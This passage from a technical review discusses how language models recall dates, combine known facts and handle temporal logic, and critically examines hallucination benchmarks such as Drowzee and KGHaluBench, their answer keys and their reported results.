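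Cheng and colleagues showed that outdated versions of a page can far outnumber current ones in training data. A model trained on such data would plausibly favor a former office-holder's name over the current one's, but Cheng and colleagues did not ask models about office-holders.

*Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Mikolov and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence that models recall dates poorly. The researchers collected more than 8,000 news events from 2018 to 2024. They put candidate dates in front of each headline ("It is 13 April, 2022") and took the year for which the model gave the sentence the highest probability. If the year was right, they tested the month, and then the day. The best open model they tested, Gemma-2 27B, found the right year for 55% of the events, compared with 14% for guessing, and the full date for only 2%. The instruction-tuned version of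 the same model got 44% of the years right.

These models are now two years old, and some of the events probably happened too late to appear in their training text. Still, the results suggest why intervals are harder than single dates. If a model had a 55% chance of recalling each of an interval's two years, and the two were independent, it would get both right only 30% of the time. The experiment did not ask for start and end dates, however, and independence is only an assumption, since a model trained on a lot of text about a television series probably recalls both or neither.

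### How a model combines a year with a fact

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, examined how models choose among answers that are right at different times. A typical prompt was "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", which should continue with "Real Madrid", or with "Juventus" if the year is changed to 2020. They studied four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using facts from 2010 to 2020.

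These models process text in a stack of layers. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a component called an MLP then transforms the information at each token. Niwa and colleagues blocked particular tokens from receiving information about the year and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They found two routes:

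- In the early to middle layers, the year affects the representation of the subject, here "Cristiano Ronaldo", and the end of the prompt then draws on that representation.
- From the middle layers onward, the last token of the prompt takes in the year directly, and MLPs in the upper layers turn it into a preference for one answer.

To test whether the year affects the answer through the subject's name, the researchers copied the model's internal state at the end of the name from a run with one year into a run with another. This raised the score of the first year's answer and lowered that of the second year's, while answers for other years changed little. A general "2010" signal, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The state therefore seems to hold information specific to Ronaldo in 2010.

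The effects of the two routes are roughly additive. Among prompts where at least one route contributed, both did in 73% to 82% of cases. The route through the subject accounted for 64% to 75% of the combined effect for facts about offices people held, but only 20% to 46% for facts about membership of sports teams.

This is good causal evidence about successful recall, but Niwa and colleagues kept only prompts that the models answered correctly. A model may answer "Holm" because the year has too little influence on either route, leaving the more familiar name as the most likely output. This is conjecture, but the same methods could test it on wrong answers. Word order may also matter. A token can only draw on what comes before it, so in "Who was mayor of the town in 2022?" the year comes too late to affect the representation of the town. Niwa and colleagues studied only prompts that begin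 with the year, and whether moving the date to the front reduces errors has yet to be tested.

### Splitting dates, ordering years and doing arithmetic

A model that recalls Lund's dates still has to compare them with the date in the question. One suspected obstacle is tokenisation, which cuts text into pieces before the model processes it. Gemma 3 splits the year 2034 into four digits and the Hausa month name "Oktoba" into three meaningless pieces. The other suspected obstacle is the model's internal representation of time, which may not place years in a usable order.

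Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared two measures of how each model handles dates. The first is how badly tokenisation breaks up the dates. The second, which they call temporal linearity, is how accurately a linear formula can read the day, month and year from the model's internal state. They translated 750 English questions on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, and wrote each version in four date formats, for a total of 15,000 questions.

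| Languages | Effect of broken-up dates on accuracy | Effect of temporal linearity |
|---|---|---|
| English, German, Chinese | 0.009, not significant | 0.087 |
| Arabic, Hausa | −0.126 | weaker predictor |

The figures are regression coefficients for a change of one standard deviation, fitted to 285,000 answers from 19 models. In English, how a model splits a date seems to matter little, but in Arabic and Hausa it was the better predictor of failure.

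Both results are correlations. A model with a more orderly representation of years may be more accurate because it is better in other ways, and Bhatia and colleagues did not alter the representation to see whether accuracy changed. Some of the accuracy figures are also odd. GPT-4o scored 54% in English but 71% in Arabic, and the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters averaged 17%, while the one with 4 billion averaged 42%. Bhatia and colleagues asked for only the final answer, so some of these failures may have more to do with the form of the reply than with reasoning about time.

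Researchers usually divide reasoning about time into date arithmetic and temporal understanding, such as working out which event came first. Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, tested whether these are separate skills. Two existing benchmarks, Test of Time and TRAM, contain both kinds of question. Abbood and colleagues trained six open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on one kind of question from one benchmark, then tested them on both kinds from both benchmarks.

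Training raised accuracy on new questions from the same set by 7 to 23 percentage points. On questions of the same kind from the other benchmark, accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points. If date arithmetic were a single skill, practice on one benchmark should have helped on the other. Training on TRAM's arithmetic questions did raise accuracy on its understanding questions by 11 points, but the responses showed that this came largely from learning the answer format. The experiment therefore doesn't support the usual division into skills, but it doesn't rule it out either, since training that mostly teaches a format would not transfer even if the skills were real.

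Abbood and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how much each question requires each of 18 abilities. Training improved performance most on questions that require everyday knowledge, social knowledge and verbal comprehension, even when the researchers had chosen training questions that require arithmetic or logic. Training on 428 hard mathematics and logic problems unrelated to time improved the models' calculation and logic, but their accuracy on the temporal questions did not change.

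This seems to conflict with the Ben 10 answer, where Claude 3.5 gave the right dates but failed to compare them. The explanation may be that few benchmark questions require difficult calculation. Calculation was the greatest demand in only 15 of the 8,530 training questions. A test with unusual time windows, like "from the first to the third year after 2000", could depend much more on arithmetic, and the results of Abbood and colleagues do not apply to it.

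### The current year

The answer to a question about the present depends on what date the model assumes. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this by asking models to state the current year and by having them continue phrases like "In 2019 there". A model that continues with "was" treats 2019 as past, while "will" treats it as future. The year implied by the model's grammar is the first one for which the present and future forms become more likely than the past forms.

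In 13 base models, the implied year was on average within 10 months of the end of the training data. Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method was off by 2.7 years for the same models. The stated year was erratic in base models and became stable only in post-training. When van Adrichem and colleagues removed or shifted the years in the post-training examples of a small open model, OLMo2-1B, its stated year changed accordingly.

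They then tried to update the model by putting "The current year is" and a target year into its instructions. After training with such instructions, OLMo2-1B stated the right year for 94.6% of 351 targets between 1900 and 2250, but its implied year matched the target in only 1.7% of cases. Among larger Gemma and Qwen models, the highest match rate for the implied year was 53%, from a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters that stated the right year every time.

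Stating today's date in a test prompt is still sensible because it makes the question's meaning clear, but the model may still treat the end of its training data as the present. This might lead to outdated answers, but that is conjecture, because van Adrichem and colleagues tested verb tenses and stated years, not facts about office-holders. GPT-4o's changed answer about Biden's meeting with Xi suggests that dates in the prompt can sometimes affect factual answers.

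### False answers learned in post-training

A model without the right answer may have learned a wrong one from its own output, a possibility left out by the argument at the start of this section, which assumes that the model must guess or abstain. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that models learn wrong answers this way when they practise factual questions with reinforcement learning.

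Current models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the reward in training usually depends only on the final answer. In one of Atmakuru and Goyal's illustrations, a model suggests that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts this, and ends with a correct answer. The reward then reinforces the whole text, including the statement about Arizona.

Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on two sets of factual questions. They extracted false statements from responses with correct final answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement among the options. They then compared how often the model chose the false statement before and after the training step that had rewarded it. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. It rose by 0.17 points for false statements that earned no reward because the models produced them on questions outside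 the training set.

Retracting a false statement made almost no difference to the increase, which for each model was within 0.2 points of the increase for statements it had not retracted. The effect was strongest on questions that a model rarely got right, and the false statements mostly persisted through a second round of training. When "None of the above" was the correct choice, the models picked it 7.23 points less often after the reward. This experimental result supports the claim that rewarding only right answers makes models less likely to abstain, at least when they have already produced a falsehood on the subject.

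The effect is modest, and choosing a statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. However, Atmakuru and Goyal also found that after the reward, the model became much more likely to write the false statement in reply to the original question. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, decided which statements were false, so some may have been mislabelled. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters. Developers of the leading commercial models use similar training methods, but it is unknown whether the same happens in those models.

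A question can therefore have a right answer that the model has never seen and a wrong one that it has seen many times. Suppose a model practised questions about the town, wrote "Holm was still mayor in 2022" while reasoning, and earned a reward for a correct answer about something else. It might later name Holm from memory. A search of the pretraining text would not find the sentence, because the model wrote it, and developers seldom publish such output.

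If a model gives scattered answers when asked the same question several times, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Kalai's birthday, it appears to be guessing. The same wrong answer every time could be either a memorised falsehood or a guess the model tends to repeat. When developers of an open model release intermediate versions, testers can also ask the version from before reinforcement learning. If that version abstains or gives scattered answers and the finished model always answers "Holm", the model probably acquired the false answer in post-training.

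## New questions derived from known facts by logical rules

A tester can write a question with an unseen answer by combining facts that a model has probably read. For example, reference works list the prizes won by the novelist Haruki Murakami and those won by Bob Dylan, but few writers are likely to have asked whether the two men have won the same prize. The tester can find the answer by comparing the two lists.

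Deriving questions also saves the tester from looking up each answer. If the recorded facts are true and the rule is valid, the conclusion is true, and a program can apply the rule thousands of times. Drowzee, the test generator from 2024, works this way. However, its answer key is only as reliable as its facts and rules, and both are incomplete.

### How Drowzee builds a question

Li and colleagues started with a full download of Wikipedia and with Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. For every entity (such as a person, film, disease or asteroid) and every relation, their program collected the triples with that entity as subject or object. After filtering, they had 1,647,206 facts about 54,483 entities in nine subject areas, such as history, health and mathematics.

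They then derived new facts with Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and asks what follows from them. Drowzee has five kinds of rule. All the examples except the one for negation are from the 2024 paper.

| Rule | Recorded facts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Dylan won the Nobel Prize in Literature | "Dylan did not win the Nobel Prize in Literature" is false |
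| Symmetry | Haruki Murakami is different from Haruki Uemura (a judoka) | Haruki Uemura is different from Haruki Murakami |
| Inverse | Richard Brautigan is an influence on Murakami | Murakami is among those Brautigan influenced |
| Transitivity | Murakami is in Kyoto, and Kyoto is in Japan | Murakami is in Japan |
| Composition | Murakami's awards and Dylan's awards | Whether they have an award in common |

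A composite rule chains several simpler steps. For the two writers, the database contains facts such as member(gunzo_prize, murakami_awards), which places the Gunzo Prize on Murakami's list. The rule for a common award can be written as

same_member(X, Y) :- member(A, X), member(A, Y).

The sign ":-" means "if", so lists X and Y have a common member if some award A is on both. Drowzee runs the query same_member(murakami_awards, dylan_awards) in Prolog, which compares the lists and returns "no" if they share no award.

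A template turns the result into English. For this kind of relation, the template is "Is it true that [subject] and [object] share [relation]?", which gives a question like "Is it true that Haruki Murakami and Bob Dylan share an award?" The expected answer is no. A second template reverses the claim with an antonym, so the question becomes whether the two men have "totally different" awards, and the expected answer becomes yes. A language model then tidies up the grammar.

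### Where the rules break down

The inverse rule is sound as long as the tester picks the right inverse, such as "killed" for "killed by". Swapping the two names is not enough, because "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B", as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes. A test built on such a swap may mark a model correct for reversing facts that should not be reversed.

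Symmetry and transitivity hold only for some relations. If Brautigan influenced Murakami and Murakami influenced a younger novelist, Brautigan may still have had no influence on that novelist. "Located in" is transitive for places, but the example that puts Murakami in Kyoto, and therefore in Japan, needs a date because people move.

In the 2024 version, Li and colleagues kept a dictionary of relations that mean the same when the subject and object swap places. They are looser in the 2025 paper, where they write that symmetry and transitivity can both apply to relations expressed as noun phrases, and give "place of birth" as an example of a noun phrase. Taken literally, symmetry would turn "Barack Obama's place of birth is Honolulu" into "Honolulu's place of birth is Barack Obama".

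The template suggests that the intended relation was a more sensible one, whether two entities *share* a birthplace. Sharing a birthplace is symmetric, and also transitive because everyone has only one. Sharing a genre is symmetric but not transitive. A horror comedy shares a genre with a romantic comedy, and the romantic comedy shares one with a romantic drama, but the horror comedy and the romantic drama share none. Neither paper gives an error rate for the answer key, so it is unclear how many questions have this problem.

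Some logical laws hold whatever the relation means. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds metamorphic tests from 20 types of change that preserve logical meaning. For example, it replaces "All birds can fly" with "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird" and checks that the model still gives the same answer about whether Tweety can fly. The rules themselves are valid, but errors can enter when a program translates the formula into English. The prompt supplies all the premises, and these need not be true (not all birds can fly), so such a test can find faulty reasoning but reveals little about what a model knows.

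### Facts missing from the database

The two Drowzee papers handle negation differently. The 2024 version treats the denial of a recorded fact as false, which is correct if the fact is true. The paper's example starts from a false record, that Murakami won the Nobel Prize in 2016, and concludes that "Murakami did not win" is false. The inference is valid, but the conclusion is wrong because errors in the database carry over into whatever is derived from it.

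The 2025 version also treats missing facts as false. If the database has no triple recording that a person won a prize, the rule concludes that the person did not win it. This closed-world assumption is reasonable for a complete list, such as the presidents of the United States, but Wikidata is not complete. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *KGHaluBench* that Wikidata's coverage is uneven across topics, cultures and languages, and especially thin for non-English entities. Suppose it omits a regional prize that a Korean poet won. Drowzee would then expect "no" and count a correct "yes" as a hallucination. This error is most likely to affect models that have learned facts about neglected subjects that Wikidata lacks.

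How often this happens depends on which absent facts the tester asks about. With 54,483 entities, there are almost three billion ordered pairs for each relation, and nearly all are absent because they are untrue. A pair chosen at random is therefore almost certainly untrue, but it tends to produce a silly question, such as whether Murakami won an ice hockey trophy. Plausible pairs make better questions, but they are also the most likely to be true facts that nobody recorded. Neither paper estimates the resulting error.

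The "no" in the Murakami and Dylan example also relies on the absence of a recorded fact, and it depends on what counts as one award. Dylan won the arts category of Spain's Princess of Asturias Awards in 2007, when they were called the Prince of Asturias Awards, and Murakami won the literature category in 2023. If a database lists the categories as separate prizes, the answer is "no", but someone who counts them as one prize could reasonably answer "yes".

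Missing facts cannot make a "yes" answer wrong when Drowzee derives it by symmetry, inverse or transitivity, because those rules use only facts that are present. For a reliable "no", testers can choose relations that allow only one value. For example, a person has only one place of birth, so a record that names Honolulu rules out Kyoto.

### Results for Drowzee's questions

In the 2025 paper, Li and colleagues report results for 7,200 of these questions, not counting a smaller set written in temporal logic. They tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 and counted "I don't know" as a correct response. GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate, 24.7%, followed by GPT-4o with 28.1%. GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, had a rate of 42.1%, and the worst model had a rate of 59.8%. The larger open models did better than GPT-3.5, and the smaller ones did worse. Models were generally weakest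 in the natural sciences and mathematics, where many questions were about obscure objects such as individual asteroids.

Drowzee grades a model's reasoning as well as its verdict, and can fail a response that has the right verdict. Its rates are therefore not comparable with ordinary error rates on yes-or-no questions, and a rate of 59.8% does not necessarily mean that a model did worse than blind guessing.

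On average, about half the hallucinations involved faulty inference and 42% involved false knowledge, with some overlap. In one case of faulty inference, Mistral-7B listed the right facts about the 1874 Canadian federal election but answered that it did not apply to Canada. In a case of false knowledge, Llama 2 7B was asked whether General Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war. It correctly answered yes (both served in the First World War), but its explanation wrongly described Karbyshev, who died in 1945, as having been born in 1960 and fought in Chechnya. This division is rough, because GPT-4 sorted the hallucinations and was right in only about 71% of a sample of 100.

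Composite rules elicited the most hallucinations. In the 2024 paper, which covered six of the nine models, transitive rules ranked first and composite rules second, so the ranking is uncertain. Composite questions may be harder because they take more steps and require more facts, but the experiment did not separate these two effects.

All nine models are old, and no published study seems to have rerun Drowzee on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent results are in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2026), which tests models with questions drawn from databases of biomedical facts. The table shows results for models that answered without access to the databases. The last column is the square of the accuracy on simple questions. This is the accuracy to expect on questions that need two facts if the model's chance of knowing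 one doesn't depend on whether it knows the other.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct, simple questions | Correct, multi-step questions | Expected for two independent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7% | 92% | 80% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 15% | 88% | 68% | 77% |
| Llama 3 | 22% | 85% | 55% | 72% |
| BioGPT | 30% | 78% | 40% | 61% |

The accuracy of GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, drops only slightly more on multi-step questions than it would if the model's only problem were sometimes not knowing one of the facts. The accuracy of the older and weaker models drops considerably more than missing facts would explain, which suggests that they also have trouble combining facts. The comparison is crude, because some questions may need more than two facts and the facts in multi-step questions may be harder. Still, it is a reason to expect current models to hallucinate much less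 on questions like Drowzee's.

### Missing knowledge or failure to combine facts

Drowzee's method assumes that the model has learned the underlying facts, but Li and colleagues did not test it on those facts separately. A wrong answer about Murakami and Dylan could mean that the model has not learned about their awards, or that it has but fails to compare them. There is some evidence that Llama 2 lacked the facts needed for the question about Karbyshev, because it answered normally when the researchers supplied them.

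Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, separate the two explanations by first testing whether the model knows the individual facts. Their questions combine dated facts, for instance by asking which of two inventions came first. A question counts only if the model answers consistently about each fact under several wordings and answers each sub-question correctly on its own. If it then gets the combined question wrong, lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

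Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were about equally reliable on the single facts, at 88% to 90%, but differed widely in how well they combined two of them. Among the questions that passed the checks, Qwen3-8B failed on none, Qwen2.5-7B on 12% and DeepHermes-3 on 47%. These percentages come from only 17, 25 and 19 questions, so even Qwen3-8B could have a true failure rate of up to about 16%. The gap between the best and worst models is still too large to be due to chance. When questions combined six facts, every model failed at least two thirds of the time.

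Yu and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B invented facts in the prompt, so it did not have to remember any. It answered all the sub-questions correctly in 36 of 165 cases, but still got the combined question wrong in most of those. The paper reports a failure rate of 89% for these 36 cases, although its breakdown by task adds up to 28 failures, or 78%. Either figure is strong evidence that small models can fail to combine facts given in the prompt.

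#### Why a model can know two facts and not combine them

Researchers often study this with two-hop questions, which need two facts in sequence. To give the birthday of Anna's best friend, a model has to find the friend and then the friend's birthday. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some of them in two-hop combinations.

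The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other combinations. If that fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued. Whether the first fact had appeared in combinations made little difference in the end.

The order of the layers explains this. The lower layers work out the intermediate answer (the friend), and the upper layers must look up the second fact (the birthday). But when the model learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers already find the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output, so the upper layers never learn to look that fact up. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making the upper and lower halves of the model share parameters and running the text through them twice. The model then succeeded on all types of two-hop question.

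Other experiments support the main point. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models could identify a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but could not combine the two facts for people held out of the two-hop training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B failed to combine two newly taught invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation if the real facts had already appeared in many combinations during pretraining.

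A model is less likely to know obscure facts, and even if it does, it has probably seldom seen them combined with others. Either problem could explain a high hallucination rate on questions about asteroids.

#### The reversal curse

Drowzee's inverse rule seems to target a different known weakness, called the reversal curse. A model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" may be unable to say who Bob's wife is. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists this, along with failures to combine facts, among the fundamental weaknesses of language models. The curse is now less absolute than it first seemed. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data of a one-billion-parameter model and raised its rate of correct reversals from almost zero to 50%.

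A model may pass such a test without representing the two statements as the same fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models whose training had reduced the problem and found signs that the models store the two directions separately.

However, the reversal curse probably explains few of Drowzee's results, because it concerns questions where the model has to produce a missing name. Drowzee's questions contain both names, as in "Is it true that Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami?", so the model can recall the fact in whichever direction it learned it.

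#### The effect of written reasoning

Most failures to combine facts occur when a model has to answer immediately. When Yu and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning first, failures fell to between a fifth and a third of the earlier rate. Once a model has written "Anna's best friend is Maria", a two-hop question becomes a simple one about Maria.

Drowzee's prompt includes an instruction to think step by step, but the 2025 version also requires "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" at the beginning of the answer. The models tested were not built to reason at length before replying, so they had to give a verdict before writing any steps that might have helped. The answer about Ben 10 fits this pattern, since Claude 3.5 began with "Yes" and then gave dates that contradicted it. The format may therefore have caused some of the faulty inference that Li and colleagues found. They could test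 this by asking the same questions again with the verdict at the end.

Current models usually reason before they give a visible answer, so the required format should matter much less to them. The weakness persists in recent experiments when models answer without written reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters after pretraining on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The best models were right about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. The leading commercial models are far larger, so the result may not apply to them.

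Another remedy is to store the conclusions in the model so that it doesn't have to derive them. Li and colleagues tried this in 2024 with methods that edit individual facts in open models. About 150 edits clearly improved answers to related questions, but after more than 1,000 edits the models began to produce large amounts of meaningless text.

### Several facts about one entity

*KGHaluBench* creates new questions without logical derivation. Its program picks a random entity from Wikidata and three random facts about it, then asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes those facts. One question asks about the actor Robin Williams and requires his occupation, place of birth and children. The combination is probably new to the model, but Wikipedia often states each fact, so most of the answers are not new. Since the model does not have to derive anything from the facts,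 errors point to gaps in its knowledge or recall.

Gaps in the database are also less harmful here than in Drowzee. The program asks only about facts that Wikidata contains, and it skips entities with fewer than three usable facts. Missing facts therefore narrow the range of questions but do not put a false "no" in the answer key.

Robertson and colleagues give one point for each correct fact, up to three. An abstention earns one point, and a response that does not match the entity's description earns none. They then adjust a model's accuracy for the difficulty of the questions it happened to get:

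weighted accuracy = accuracy × D / (average D), with D = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(Q − P))).

Q measures how hard the three facts are to recall, and P uses page views and similar statistics to measure how well known the entity is. α controls how sharply difficulty rises. Each of 25 models answered ten sets of 150 questions. The table shows results for six of the models, in percent. The last two columns exclude abstentions.

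| Model | Weighted accuracy | Abstentions | Responses that did not match the entity | Facts wrong or missing in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 23.9 |
| Grok 4 | 63.7 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.6 | 0.3 | 10.8 | 28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.2 | 49.4 | 13.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9 | 31.2 | 43.6 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 | 2.5 | 60.2 | 51.7 |

Large models usually identify what a question is about but still get details wrong. About 40% of the responses from the larger commercial models had exactly one wrong fact. Robertson and colleagues call all of these hallucinations. This overstates the problem, because they count a fact as wrong even if the response says nothing false and only leaves it out, as when a model omits Williams's children.

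The ranking also depends on how many points an abstention earns. Claude Sonnet 4 declined almost half the questions and could earn at most a third of the points for those, which explains much of the gap between its score and GPT-5's. The benefit of abstaining is clearest in the two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Both gave a response that matched the entity for 38.8% of the questions, so their knowledge seems about equal. But Gemma hallucinated about the entity in 58.7% of all its responses and Llama in only 30.0%, because Llama declined more often.

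## Temporal questions written in a formal logic of time

Drowzee's rules for places, prizes and influences do not use dates. In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues added questions whose answers depend on the year and wrote them as formulas in metric temporal logic.

Metric temporal logic extends linear temporal logic, which engineers use to state how a system should behave over time, for example that every request eventually gets a reply. Linear temporal logic can't express how soon the reply must come. Metric temporal logic adds a time window, so a formula can require the reply to come 10 to 20 seconds later or, in Drowzee's case, an event to happen 10 to 20 years later.

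### The operators

Let φ and ψ stand for statements that are true in some years and false in others, such as "Charles Dickens is alive". The window [a, b] runs from a to b years after t, the year in question.

| Operator | Symbol | True in year t if |
|---|---|---|
| Finally | F[a,b] φ | φ is true in at least one year from t + a to t + b |
| Globally | G[a,b] φ | φ is true in every year from t + a to t + b |
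| Next | X φ | φ is true in year t + 1 |
| Until | φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ is true in some year t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ is true in every year from t to the year before t′ |

If φ is a recorded fact valid from year s to year e, the years in which the whole formula is true also form an interval. A program can calculate the ends of this interval from s, e, a and b by addition and subtraction, so it does not need to check these conditions year by year.

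For "finally", the window has to share at least one year with the fact's interval. It must therefore start no later than e and end no earlier than s, which gives t + a ≤ e and t + b ≥ s, or

s − b ≤ t ≤ e − a.

The paper's example uses Dickens's lifetime, [1812, 1870], and the Victorian era, [1837, 1901]. "Finally within 0 to 40 years, the Victorian era" is true from 1797 (1837 − 40) to 1901 (1901 − 0). The 40-year window starting in 1797 just reaches the era's first year, and 1901 is the last year of the era itself.

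For "globally", the whole window has to fit inside the fact's interval, so t + a ≥ s and t + b ≤ e, or

s − a ≤ t ≤ e − b.

"Globally from year 30 to year 50, the Victorian era" is therefore true from 1837 − 30 = 1807 to 1901 − 50 = 1851. If the window is longer than the era, as with [0, 70], the formula is never true. "Next" only moves the interval back by a year, so "next, the Victorian era" is true from 1836 to 1900.

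"Until" needs two facts. For example, "Dickens until the Victorian era, within 10 to 20 years" is true from 1817 to 1861. Dickens has to be alive in year t, so t can't be earlier than 1812. The Victorian era, which began in 1837, also has to be under way within the next 20 years, so the first possible year is 1837 − 20 = 1817.

The last year depends on when Dickens died. He has to be alive in every year before t′, and his last year was 1870, so t′ can be 1871 at the latest. Since t′ is at least 10 years after t, the last possible t is 1861. If φ is true from s₁ to e₁ and ψ from s₂ to e₂, the general rule is

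max(s₁, s₂ − b) ≤ t ≤ min(e₁ + 1, e₂) − a.

This holds when a is at least 1 and ψ becomes true no later than the year after φ ends.

### Yes, no and nested questions

Once the program has the interval, it can produce a "yes" question by choosing a year inside it or a "no" question by choosing a year outside it. For "finally within 0 to 40 years, the Victorian era", the answer is "yes" for 1850 and "no" for 1790, because the window from 1790 ends in 1830, seven years before the era began. A template then puts the formula and the year into English.

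The Ben 10 question works the same way. The series ran from 2005 to 2008 and the window is [1, 3], so the "finally" formula is true from 2005 − 3 = 2002 to 2008 − 1 = 2007. The question asks about 2000, which is outside that range, so the answer is no. Claude 3.5 had the dates and the window right but answered yes. It failed only at the last step, which was to recognize that the window closes in 2003, before the series starts in 2005.

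Because the result is another interval of years, a second operator can take it as input. "Globally from year 30 to year 50, the Victorian era" is true from 1807 to 1851. Adding "finally within 0 to 5 years" in front makes the formula true from 1802 to 1851, and a third operator could be applied to that interval. Negation is slightly more complicated because the program has to keep track of more than one interval. "Not the Victorian era", for example, is true before 1837 and again after 1901.

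A tester can produce unlimited questions this way, but many of them are the same question worded differently. "Finally within 0 to 40 years, finally within 0 to 5 years" means the same as "finally within 0 to 45 years". All formulas about only the Victorian era also depend on the same two dates. A model that misdates the era will tend to fail many of them, so a thousand such questions provide much less evidence than a thousand questions about different facts.

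Nesting makes questions harder, at least for older models. In *LTLBench*, Tang and Belle (2024) generated random linear temporal logic formulas about invented events and computed the answers with NuSMV, a program that checks whether a system satisfies a formula. To keep nested formulas readable, they split each one into numbered claims, such as "C1: Event2 will happen eventually" followed by "C2: C1 will always be true at any future time".

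In the main test, six models had to answer "True" or "False" to 2,000 problems with three operators each, without writing out any steps. They scored between 54% and 60%, where chance is 50%, and the best was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. In a separate set with only two events, accuracy fell sharply from one operator to two and was close to chance with more.

### Drowzee's results on temporal questions

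Li and colleagues put 1,800 temporal questions to the same nine models from 2023 and 2024 that answered the non-temporal ones.

| Questions | Number | Lowest hallucination rate | Highest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-temporal | 7,200 | 24.7% | 59.8% |
| Temporal | 1,800 | 16.7% | 39.2% |

Temporal questions with negation led to the fewest hallucinations, and those with "finally", "globally" and "until" led to the most. This is roughly what one would expect if calculating with time windows is difficult, since negating a claim does not add a window. But the operators also differ in how strange they sound in English, so the ranking does not establish why some are harder.

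Li and colleagues present temporal questions as crucial for eliciting hallucinations, yet their temporal questions elicited fewer hallucinations than their other questions did. With this many questions, chance accounts for only about two percentage points either way, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

The two sets differ in more than time, so one can't conclude that time is easy for models. The sets use different facts. Only facts with recorded years can go into a temporal question, and things with a recorded start and end, like wars and television series, may well be better known than the asteroids that models had so much trouble with in the non-temporal set. The templates and the number of facts that a question requires also differ. The "finally" question about the Victorian era needs the dates of one period, while the question about Murakami and Dylan needs two lists of prizes.

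How precisely a model has to know the dates also depends on how the tester picks the year. Suppose a model believes that the Victorian era lasted from 1842 to 1896, when it actually lasted from 1837 to 1901. For "finally within 0 to 40 years", the model would calculate 1802 to 1896 instead of 1797 to 1901. If the tester picks a year at random between 1700 and 2000, the model answers wrongly for 10 of the 301 possible years, or about 3%. If the tester picks only from the three years on either side of each boundary, it is wrong half the time.

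A set of temporal questions can therefore be easy or hard with the same facts and operators. To test how well a model knows dates, a tester should choose years near the boundaries and report how near they were. Questions exactly on a boundary are risky, though, because their answers can depend on a convention. For example, in 1861 the "until" formula requires Dickens to be alive until 1871. He died in June 1870, so few people would agree that the formula is true.

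### Whether the questions are good English

Some of Drowzee's questions ask whether something would "globally happen" in a range of years. In temporal logic, "globally" means "at every moment", but in everyday English it usually means "all over the world", so a reader could reasonably object that the Victorian era did not happen globally. "Finally" can also mislead, because it suggests a long wait or the last item in a series, while the operator requires only that something be true at least once in the range.

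"Until" causes more trouble because it sounds natural. For example, "Dickens until the Victorian era, within 10 to 20 years" is true in 1850 under the logic, because Dickens was alive from 1850 to 1859 and the Victorian era was still under way in 1860, ten years later. Most people would understand "until the Victorian era" as "until the era began", and in 1850 it had begun 13 years earlier. On that reading, the era has to begin 10 to 20 years after the year in question, so the statement is true only from 1817 to 1827. The answer is therefore "no" for 34 of the 45 years for which the logic gives "yes". A model that answers "no" for 1850 would be marked wrong, although its answer arguably fits the English better than the "yes" in the answer key.

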